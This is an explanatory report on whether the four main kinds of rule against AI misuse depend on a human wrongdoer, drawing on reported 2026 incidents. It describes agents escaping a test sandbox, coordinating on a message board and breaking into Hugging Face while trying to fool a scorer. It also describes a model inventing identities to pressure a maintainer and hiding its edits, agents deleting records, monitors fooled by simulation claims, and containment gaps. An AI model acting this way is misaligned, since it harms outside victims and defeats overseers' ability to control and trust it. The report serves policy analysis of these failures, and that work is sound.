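# Do Rules Against AI Misuse Depend on a Human Wrongdoer?

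## Four kinds of rule against AI misuse, and harm that no human directs

Rules against AI misuse are the laws, licences and company policies meant to stop people from using artificial intelligence to do harm. There are four main kinds. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require sellers to identify their customers. Export controls limit what a company may send abroad, and to whom. Access restrictions keep some people from using the most capable AI models, and criminal liability lets courts punish offenders afterwards. Each kind is aimed at a recognisable wrongdoer, such as a customer with a false passport, a front company buying for an army, or a hacker.

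The events of 2026 do not fit that picture well. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or code, with little human approval. In July, OpenAI revealed that a system it was testing had escaped from its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed similar incidents. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a former Justice Department official who saw no sign that the companies had directed their agents to enter anyone else's network. The break-ins had real victims, but no suspicious customer, foreign buyer or hacker was behind them.

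### The four instruments

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a seller to verify who a customer is, and sometimes why they are buying, before serving them. The seller must turn away customers who cannot show who they are. When someone opens a bank account, for example, the clerk asks for a passport, checks the name against lists of people the bank may not serve, and may ask where the money comes from. Proposals for AI usually place this duty on companies that rent out computing power, since large models need a great deal of it.

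An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. A maker of night-vision goggles, for instance, must apply for a licence before shipping them to a buyer overseas. Officials consider the destination, the buyer and the planned use, then grant the licence, grant it with conditions or refuse it. Governments have also applied export controls to advanced AI chips.

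Under an access restriction, a developer or government limits who may use a capable AI model, or what they may use it for. For example, a developer whose model is very good at finding security flaws in software might offer it only to vetted security teams. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version. The developer reserves models with dangerous capabilities for vetted users and approved purposes, and can reduce the access of a user who often triggers the safety monitors. The restriction is aimed at people the developer suspects of wanting to do harm, and it works by shutting them out.

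Criminal liability applies after the harm, though the prospect of it may deter people beforehand. If a man has a chatbot write his scam emails, prosecutors can charge him with fraud, just as if he had typed them himself. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, treats the human user as the simplest case, because using an AI system essentially doesn't change the legal analysis.

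All four kinds of rule seem to assume that a human is behind the harm, and that this person can be identified, intends the harm, and can be stopped by a refusal or the threat of prison. This report calls this the human-wrongdoer assumption. The four may not depend on it equally. A bank clerk needs a name and some documents, whereas a prosecutor usually has to prove the defendant's state of mind.

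### The mental element of a crime

Most crimes consist of a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element, or *mens rea*. Someone who takes another person's umbrella by mistake is not a thief, because the mental element is missing. The common forms of *mens rea* are intent, knowledge and recklessness. People act with intent when they mean to bring about the result. They act knowingly when they are aware of the facts that make their conduct criminal, even if they don't know that a law forbids it. Some regulatory offences, including breaches of export controls, can also require that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

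Recklessness matters a good deal for AI because it does not require anyone to want the harm. Just Security illustrates it with Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose two large dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other animals in about thirty incidents. People had repeatedly warned her about the dogs, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to control them. She kept walking them unmuzzled through her apartment building, and they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, among other charges. California's Supreme Court later explained that the malice needed for such a conviction requires only awareness of endangering someone's life.

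Criminal convictions are still hard to win, especially against companies. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives knew about the design flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted. Convicting someone of aiding a crime is harder than convicting the person who committed it, because the helper must have wanted the crime to succeed. A developer whose general-purpose model is used in a stranger's fraud therefore faces little risk of criminal liability. Offences that require no mental element are rare. For these reasons, Just Security worries that an AI system acting on its own could leave real victims and "no obvious person to punish".

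### Misuse, misalignment and undirected harm

Misuse is harm that a human wants and uses an AI system to bring about. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals, or using means, that its developer and user did not intend. Shah and colleagues separate the two by asking which actor has bad intent, because the answer changes the defence. The developer tries to keep a human with bad intent away from the dangerous capability. If the system is misaligned, the developer tries to train it better and, in case that fails, monitors it and limits its access, much as a company would guard against an untrustworthy employee. Their definition of misuse is slightly narrower than the one given here, since it covers only users who go against the developer's wishes. It excludes a developer who builds a model to commit crimes, which counts as misuse here.

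Rules against misuse also assume that the AI system does what its user tells it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes an aligned system as one that tries to do what its designers or users want. On this account, a person with a harmful plan needs an aligned system, because one that ignores its operator can't be used to carry out the plan. The paper concerns future AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work, and it argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. If that is right, success against misalignment leaves more misuse for the rules to prevent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise observes that human misuse can begin with a system working exactly as intended, and that a system can do severe harm without any hostility.

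Undirected harm is the broadest of these terms. It means harm that an AI system causes without any human asking for it or intending it, and it includes harm from ordinary mistakes as well as from misalignment. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

The word "unintentional" would be misleading here. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, sorts each risk by who caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. It counts an outcome as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. An agent that breaks into a server as a step towards finishing its task could therefore fall under "AI, intentional", although no human intended the break-in. The four instruments depend on what a human wanted, so that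 is what matters here.

Some cases are hard to classify as either misuse or harm that no human directs. Suppose an agent browsing the web follows an instruction that a stranger has planted on a page, and starts sending out private data. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) classes this as unintentional harm because it considers only the operator, the person or company that set the agent running for a purpose. Under the definitions used here, it is misuse by an outsider, because somebody wrote the planted instruction and presumably wanted the data.

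### Four degrees of human direction

Human involvement comes in degrees, and the arguments over the rules make more sense with four of them laid out:

1. A human orders the harm. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets.
2. A human sets a lawful goal and the agent chooses a harmful means. In another of their examples, a hypothetical one, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment.
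3. A developer's own system acts against its limits during testing or internal use. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI research model used a crypto wallet without permission to pay the fees for testing an app, as Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reported.
4. An agent runs with no owner. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, imagines "Lucy", an agent that has put money in a wallet only it controls and copied itself to a rented server.

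People who write rules against misuse generally have ordered harm in mind. Lawful goals pursued by harmful means are harder, and some cases are real. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), agents trained to trade stocks develop pump-and-dump schemes, in which a trader talks up a share and then sells it, without anyone asking them to. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, describes an agent that published an attack on a software engineer after he rejected its code. If its operator had asked for the attack, it would have been an ordered harm, but the engineer would have had trouble telling the difference.

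The wallet incident did almost no damage, since the tokens belonged to a test network and had little real-world value. It is still instructive because one company was both the developer, which trains the system, and the operator, which sets it running. Nobody bought or rented anything, so there was no seller to check a customer's identity.

Most of the current dispute in the United States concerns agents that choose harmful means to a lawful goal and developers' own systems that break their limits. Tucker reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress the bureau should go after people who created rogue models intending to commit a crime. That would seem to exclude every company that disclosed a break-in. Stanciuc (2026) finds in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House favours lawsuits over new rules, while experts doubt that existing law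 covers rogue agents and Congress is drafting bills. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in. Lopez notes that the state knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI.

The ownerless agent, one that runs on resources no identifiable person or company controls or answers for, remains hypothetical. "No AI system like this has yet been documented," Lopez writes. The admission carries some weight because Lopez runs an institute that works on legal frameworks for AI accountability and is arguing that the problem deserves attention now. Lopez also holds that no current technological barrier prevents such an agent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical in February, reporting in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models could not yet reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. But the test results they show come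 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which are far less capable than today's models, so it is unclear how near such an agent might be.

An agent can appear to have no owner when it does have one. In September 2026, people were getting emails from AI agents that begged for $20 and warned that they would otherwise be shut down. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann 2026) reported that a company, iLands, had created them. In the Hugging Face case, too, the owner was unknown for a time. Chocron and colleagues note that nothing standard in the attack traffic pointed to OpenAI, and that the link emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations connected. They add that human attackers are hard to trace in the same way. Investigators have identified unknown owners in many such cases, if slowly, but when an agent has no owner, there is nobody for them to find.

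### Would the four fail together?

Nobody expects any one of these instruments to stop every harm, so the usual approach is to combine them. Bengio and colleagues call this defence-in-depth and define it as several layers of *independent* safeguards, so that if one fails the others still hold. Its strength depends on that independence. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four safeguards fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in ten thousand. But if all four depend on the same condition, and each fails exactly when that condition is missing, they fail together one time in ten, and the extra three add no protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

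KYC rules, export controls, access restrictions and criminal liability might all fail for the same reason, and at the same time, once no human directs the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. It compares several regulatory systems and finds that they all govern technology in much the same way, through four main stages, and that AI autonomy causes trouble at every stage because it obscures what the AI system is doing and weakens control over it. Rules with similar structures may well fail in similar ways, but this is only an argument from resemblance, and the paper covers governance in general rather than these four instruments.

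*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that without new infrastructure to tie each agent to a legally responsible party in real time, the harm agents do will not be attributable to any "clearly identifiable legal person". It also holds that, because of published incidents, a company deploying an agent already knows or ought to know that this kind of harm can occur. A court can therefore still name a careless company as the responsible party, even if the company had no malicious intent. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes between making agents identifiable, so that the humans behind them answer for what the agents do, and holding the agents themselves liable in the many cases where no human is well placed to prevent the harm.

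The assumption of a human wrongdoer can therefore fail in more than one way. When an agent harasses customers to keep them, the operator can be identified but never wanted the harassment. The same is true of a developer whose own system breaks out of a test, and that developer also has no customer to turn away. Only an ownerless agent has no human behind it. The instruments might fail together because no human meant the harm, which appears to have been true of the 2026 break-ins, or because there is no human to find, which nobody has yet documented.

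## What happened when AI agents attacked outside systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents attacked outside computers during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute. The Hugging Face break-in is the largest and best documented of these cases. It began during a test using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and use security flaws. In each task, an agent must break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are sealed-off virtual computers. To measure the models' full ability, it left off the filters that normally stop them from helping with hacking.

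The seal was incomplete because agents could install software from a package store, a shared service that OpenAI hosted with its own internet connection. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, explains how agents used the store first as a message board and then as a way out.

### From the first warning to the last shutdown

The agents began leaving each other notes in May, during training, about two months before the break-in. OpenAI's account gives this sequence:

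| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note in the package store, asking for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time an internal OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
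| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it crashed | OpenAI found the compromise, rebuilt the store and restarted its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and built a new message board | |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took over a cluster of OpenAI's research computers | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
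| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and went public |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the family of models involved, finding one last version on 29 July |

People at OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. One was an alert in June, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. They saw that agents were using the package store as a message board but advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. The repair closed the specific flaws responders had found, and the same kind of test was running again within two days.

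On 10 July an agent found login credentials, already exposed in a public dataset, for 14 Hugging Face accounts and posted them to the board. The next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from control of a single process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

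### What the agents were after

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spend six days on its premises examining the agents' behaviour. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, and had AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, do much of the reading. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined it.

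Many of these agents had impossible tasks, but within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and concluded that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They wanted to fool the scorer, and hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how it worked. METR infers that this mattered more to them than stealing answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have raised any scores.

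OpenAI's technical report offers a different reading, putting more weight on agents searching for solutions online. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the year's incidents, notes that Hugging Face's own investigators also thought the agents expected to find reference solutions there. The disagreement makes little difference to rules against misuse, because on every account the agents were trying to do well on a test, and no human wanted them to attack Hugging Face.

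If a human employee had written the agents' reasoning, a prosecutor would nonetheless have good evidence of knowledge. METR found agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces the reasoning of one agent that hesitated over "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and went ahead after another posted "GO". Others refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Such reasoning is weaker evidence about a model, because models do not always write down what drives their behaviour. It also does not show what anyone at OpenAI knew.

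METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for its analysis. OpenAI chose the review period, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything not already public. METR reports that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The review did not cover the May warnings, the events of 19 July or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of them.

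### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

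The agents could reach outside systems without escaping, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' hacking filters. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

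Some of this behavior occurred because a faulty prompt led the agent, in a number of runs, to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond the permitted scope to solve the challenge. But agents behaved similarly in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI had also never told the agents not to deceive people, because it had not been clear that a model with safety training needed that instruction. AISI remains unsure when, or to what extent, the agents realized they were dealing with the real world.

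Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos 5, offering it by invitation only through a programme for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Vetting of this kind keeps out people with bad intentions. AISI, a government institute that tests models for safety, had no bad intentions, yet the attack on the maintainer came out of its own experiment.

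### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a mistake that left an outside partner's test environment connected to the internet. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

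In all four cases the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of the exercise and deleted some of its records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped when it worked out that they were real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

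Anthropic at first described the three incidents in its July report as something close to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it revised this view, concluding that the models had read the evidence in a biased way, favouring whatever let them continue, and had been reckless. Anthropic uses "reckless" to mean tending to press on with a task even when this could do harm, not to describe the mental element of a crime.

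Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence to see how the models' behaviour would change. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real led Mythos 5 to acknowledge possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had known that its target was a real company, so Anthropic instead added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model attacked significantly less often. Because the two tests changed different evidence for different models, they do not show which kind of evidence works better.

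In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so they might take such actions less often in a real incident. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison.

### The four instruments at Hugging Face

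As in the wallet incident, there was no sale for a know-your-customer (KYC) rule to cover, because OpenAI was running its own agents on its own research infrastructure. The agents did, however, use the exposed credentials of Hugging Face users, and they launched part of the attack from an application that a customer was running on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. KYC proposals for AI are meant to cover sellers like Modal, but this customer had left the application open, so anyone on the internet could run code there, as Modal's technology chief explained in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Modal would have learned nothing about the agents by checking the customer's passport and bank details. A check by Hugging Face would not have helped either, because OpenAI was already a legitimate customer.

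Presumably OpenAI also held its chips lawfully. Its technical report describes the incident as a failure of containment. Chip controls are meant to stop foreign buyers, and OpenAI is an American company that was using its own research infrastructure. Officials had no shipment to refuse, so even perfect enforcement of the export rules would probably not have affected the attack.

Access to the model that drove most of the attack was more restricted than access to any model on the market. It was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and only a small number of its staff used it. This kept outsiders from using the model, but the harm came from inside OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was on sale to the public, though the agents in the test ran with reduced safeguards.

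Those missing safeguards may have mattered a great deal. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. It also found that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. These are OpenAI's early results about its own products, but they suggest that limits on what a model may do could have helped in a case where limits on who may use it were irrelevant.

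Access rules did hinder the victim, Hugging Face. When the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face had to run a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines instead. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) points out that the attacker was not bound by any usage policy.

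Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. No criminal charge appears to have followed, and lawyers disagree about whether hacking law covers a break-in that no human intended. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is civil. Many people made decisions that investigators could examine, including the on-call staff who let the June run continue, but so far no one is known to have wanted Hugging Face harmed.

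### What detected the attacks and ended them

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its system for sorting security signals, which uses language models, connected the signs of a break-in. But Lemieux and Abouzeid quote the company's later admission that the system did not rate the alert as critical or call out the team on duty. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' last recorded action came on the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. By then the agents had taken roughly 17,600 actions.

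The attack was already slowing when Hugging Face shut the agents out. METR found that a large share of the agents had stopped running at the same moment, around the start of 12 July, but could not establish why. The agents had also found little that helped them with the scorer. Hugging Face's defences did much to end the attack, but it is unclear how much further the agents would have gone without them.

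OpenAI learned of the attack indirectly, six days after it ended. Just after noon on 19 July, an alert flagged strange activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigation had also turned up the address of OpenAI's package store. The two companies identified the attacker by comparing technical traces, without using customer records.

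AISI was faster, and its staff stopped every run within an hour of the first alert. The alert came from its general security monitoring, which had picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days, because no one was watching the agents as they worked. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees the lack of monitoring as the failure common to the OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI cases. He said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring."

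OpenAI had a better monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But Anthropic's results are a reason not to rely on such a system alone. When Anthropic tried its own reasoning monitors on the three incidents it had reported in July, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they too treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true.

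None of these defences depended on a human wrongdoer. Hugging Face removed an intruder without knowing which model it was, who owned it or what the attack was for. The open-source maintainer only had to judge that the code was bad.

### How far the evidence reaches

All the attacks described here happened in tests where the developers or testers had deliberately turned safeguards off. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. These cases show that capable agents can attack outsiders without being told to, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use. Tests of hacking ability are also a special case, because testers instruct the agents to break into something.

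There is some evidence that the behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe work by Transluce, an independent laboratory, on agents that were only trying to retrieve public data. On three occasions in May and June, when the normal method failed, agents probed the data providers' websites for security flaws. None of the attempts succeeded. Transluce linked two of the three to OpenAI's agents and found the same pattern as early as March. These agents were in training, so these cases, too, don't show how products in public use behave.

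Every agent in the main cases had an identifiable owner who could switch it off once the problem was discovered, so the cases provide almost no evidence about ownerless agents. Hugging Face would have faced much the same attack from an ownerless agent, but it would have had no owner like OpenAI to talk to four days after the attack was disclosed.

Most of the facts also come from organisations describing their own failures. That includes AISI, although it at least reported how many runs went wrong and out of what total, which the other cases lack. Lemieux and Abouzeid stress that an incident enters the record only if somebody notices it and chooses to disclose it, and legal duties to report incidents seem to reach few of these cases. Even a sincere search can overlook incidents, as Anthropic's first search missed one in four.

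### Deviant, but not criminal

Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents from 2026, including those at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, and compared them with established theories of crime. They call the AI systems deviant, meaning that the systems departed from somebody's rule, such as a developer's policy or a website's terms. They reject the word "criminal" because it implies intent and guilt, which they think these systems lack.

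Routine activity theory carries over to AI agents better than some other theories of crime. It holds that a crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present, and it deliberately leaves the offender's motives aside. Later versions add a "handler", who restrains the offender, and a "place manager", who controls the setting. At OpenAI, the authors argue, the handler was missing because no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, and the place manager was lax because the package store let traffic out. Hugging Face's security system was a guardian that detected the signals but did not raise an alert.

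Theories that rely on fear of punishment explain these attacks poorly. Classical deterrence requires an offender who expects a penalty, and Lemieux and Abouzeid find nothing like that in the record. They see a parallel, however, with offenders who respond to punishment by changing their methods. In one experiment they cite, researchers penalised a model for writing down bad intentions, and it learned to hide them while continuing to misbehave. If this holds more widely, punishing a model in training may teach it to hide the signs that a monitor needs.

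The paper then assigns responsibility for prevention according to who controls what. The developer usually has primary responsibility because it can restrain the agent. Test partners and platforms are responsible for the settings they run, and operators for the agents they deploy. The AI system itself has no responsibility. This approach doesn't require anyone to have meant harm, but it does require a person or company in each role, and an ownerless agent would have no handler to hold responsible.

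Lemieux and Abouzeid left out incidents in which a human directed the misuse, so their sample cannot show whether controls of this kind work better or worse against people. They also present their allocation as a guide to prevention and say explicitly that it does not settle blame or legal liability. Calling the agents "not criminal" is a judgement about machines, and it leaves open whether someone at OpenAI was reckless in letting the tests go on after the warnings of May and June.

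## The case that the rules share one assumption and would fail together

None of the four kinds of rule would have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face. This might be a coincidence, because the circumstances were unusual, with a developer testing its own models with safeguards switched off. A more worrying explanation is that cloud companies, export officials, AI developers and prosecutors are all looking for a human who wants to do harm. If so, they will all miss any harm that no human intended.

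Several rules give several chances to stop a human wrongdoer, but the extra chances are worth much less when no human wants the harm. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division, that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025. The agent chose to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. As far as the account shows, nobody wanted the outage, and nobody gave a false name, smuggled a chip or talked their way into using a restricted model.

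### The four parts of the assumption

The human-wrongdoer assumption combines four claims: a human is behind the harm, others can identify that human, the human intends the harm, and someone can refuse or deter them. The table shows which of these must be true for each kind of rule to work. Access restrictions have two rows because vetting users and filtering their requests work differently.

| Rule | A human stands behind the harm | Others can identify the human | The human intends the harm | Someone can refuse or deter the human |
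|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | Yes | Yes | Usually, though recklessness is enough for some crimes | Yes, by the threat of punishment |
| KYC rule | Yes, as the customer | Yes | Only for checks on why the customer is buying | Yes, by refusing the sale |
| Access restriction: vetting users | Yes, as the user | Yes | Partly, since developers look for signs of bad intent | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing access |
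| Access restriction: filtering requests | No | No | No | No, the filter blocks a request whoever sends it |
| Export control: licence requirement | Only a buyer, who may be innocent | Yes | No | Yes, by refusing the licence |

Criminal law depends on all four claims. A U.S. executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register, directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer. The order mentions AI agents, but only as something a person uses.

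The claim about intent can be false even when several humans take part in a crime. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an agent that plans a crime and hires people to help through freelance platforms such as Fiverr. The police might well find the helpers, but the helpers might not have known they were involved in a crime. Krook argues that the agent, as an artificial entity, cannot have criminal intent either.

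Export licensing is at the other extreme, because the licence requirement applies regardless of intent. An official can refuse to let chips go to a certain country without suspecting the buyer of bad intent. Intent matters only if a company ships the chips without a licence and prosecutors charge it with a crime.

Most of these claims depend on there being a human. Without one, there is nobody to identify or deter, and nobody with an intention. Agents with no owner are therefore the hardest case for the rules, and Lopez thinks corporate liability doesn't cover them. When a known company owns the agent, deterrence works only partly. The threat of prison can't deter managers from a break-in they don't know is coming, although it may make them more careful.

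### One cause, several failures

Engineers have long dealt with common-cause failures. Suppose a nuclear power station keeps three backup generators in the same basement. Each is reliable and has its own fuel tank, but one flood can stop all three. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has concluded from operating experience at commercial nuclear plants that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems.

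Variety among the rules against AI misuse doesn't stop them from failing together if they all rely on the same assumption. *Law at the Speed of AI*, which proposes layers of checks on AI agents, warns that correlated failures weaken such layers. It therefore spreads its checks across different mechanisms, AI models and organisations. The rules against misuse already have much of this variety, since cloud companies, licensing officials, developers and courts work separately and by different methods.

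### Finding the assumptions that a plan rests on

Assumption-based planning is a method for finding such weak points before anything goes wrong. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed it for military planning. James Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) sets out five steps. Planners first list the assumptions of an existing plan. They then pick out those that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan's success depends heavily on them, and vulnerable, meaning that future events could overturn them. In the last three steps, they choose signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for these assumptions.

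Dewar explains these terms with a plan for dinner on a restaurant's patio. The diners can't control the weather, so they watch the forecast, which is a signpost. Booking a table is a shaping action, because it makes one of their assumptions more likely to hold. Asking a neighbour in advance about borrowing a car, in case their own breaks down, is a hedging action.

Nobody seems to have applied the method to all four kinds of rule, but it is easy to sketch how to do so. For criminal law, the assumption of intent is load-bearing, and the events of 2026 have already overturned it in several cases. For nearly every row of the table, the assumption that a human is behind the harm is load-bearing. This second assumption looks less vulnerable, since nobody has yet documented an agent without an owner. The first confirmed one would be an obvious signpost. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes tying every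 agent to a legally responsible party, which would be a shaping action. *Law-Following AI* proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws, which is closer to a hedge, because that design might still help if no human were in charge.

Dewar also explains that planners may state an important assumption openly at first, then forget it as it becomes part of an organisation's routine, until everyone accepts it and nobody can challenge it. Lawmakers may never have needed to state the human-wrongdoer assumption, because until recently only humans could plan a fraud or a break-in.

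Finding a vulnerable assumption doesn't show that it will fail. In 1987 Dewar's team noticed that a proposed American military doctrine assumed the country had a lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. Its drafters revised it to address this, but the lead later became more secure.

### Shared failures among alignment techniques

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied similar reasoning to technical safety measures, and believe they were the first to do so. They considered seven techniques for making AI systems safe and seven "failure modes", conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. In one, an AI system learns early in its development to pretend to be aligned. In another, checking a piece of work is about as hard as doing it. For each of the 49 pairs, Dung and Mai used published research to judge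 whether the condition would undermine the technique, and marked doubtful cases as unclear.

The three easiest techniques to adopt are training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on another model's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. They turned out to share almost all their failure modes, so a company that combines all three may get much less protection than it expects.

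Two other techniques, AI debate and representation engineering, would deal with nearly all seven conditions if developers can make them work together. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often.

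Their verdicts are judgements rather than measurements, and they call the analysis exploratory. They also left out governance and monitoring to keep it manageable, so their results don't apply directly to KYC rules or criminal law. They consider governance and monitoring promising additions because both are so different from the seven techniques. Rules against misuse could therefore be a useful backup for alignment training, even if the rules tend to fail together.

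### A worked example with invented numbers

Some invented numbers show how much a shared condition can matter. Let an attempt be any course of action that will cause harm unless one of the four rules prevents it. Suppose that one attempt in ten has no human directing it, and that each rule misses 30% of human-directed attempts and 95% of undirected ones. Suppose also that the rules miss independently within each kind, so a miss by one rule doesn't change the chance that another will miss the same attempt.

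1. All four rules miss a human-directed attempt with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%.
2. They all miss an undirected attempt with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.8145, or about 81%.
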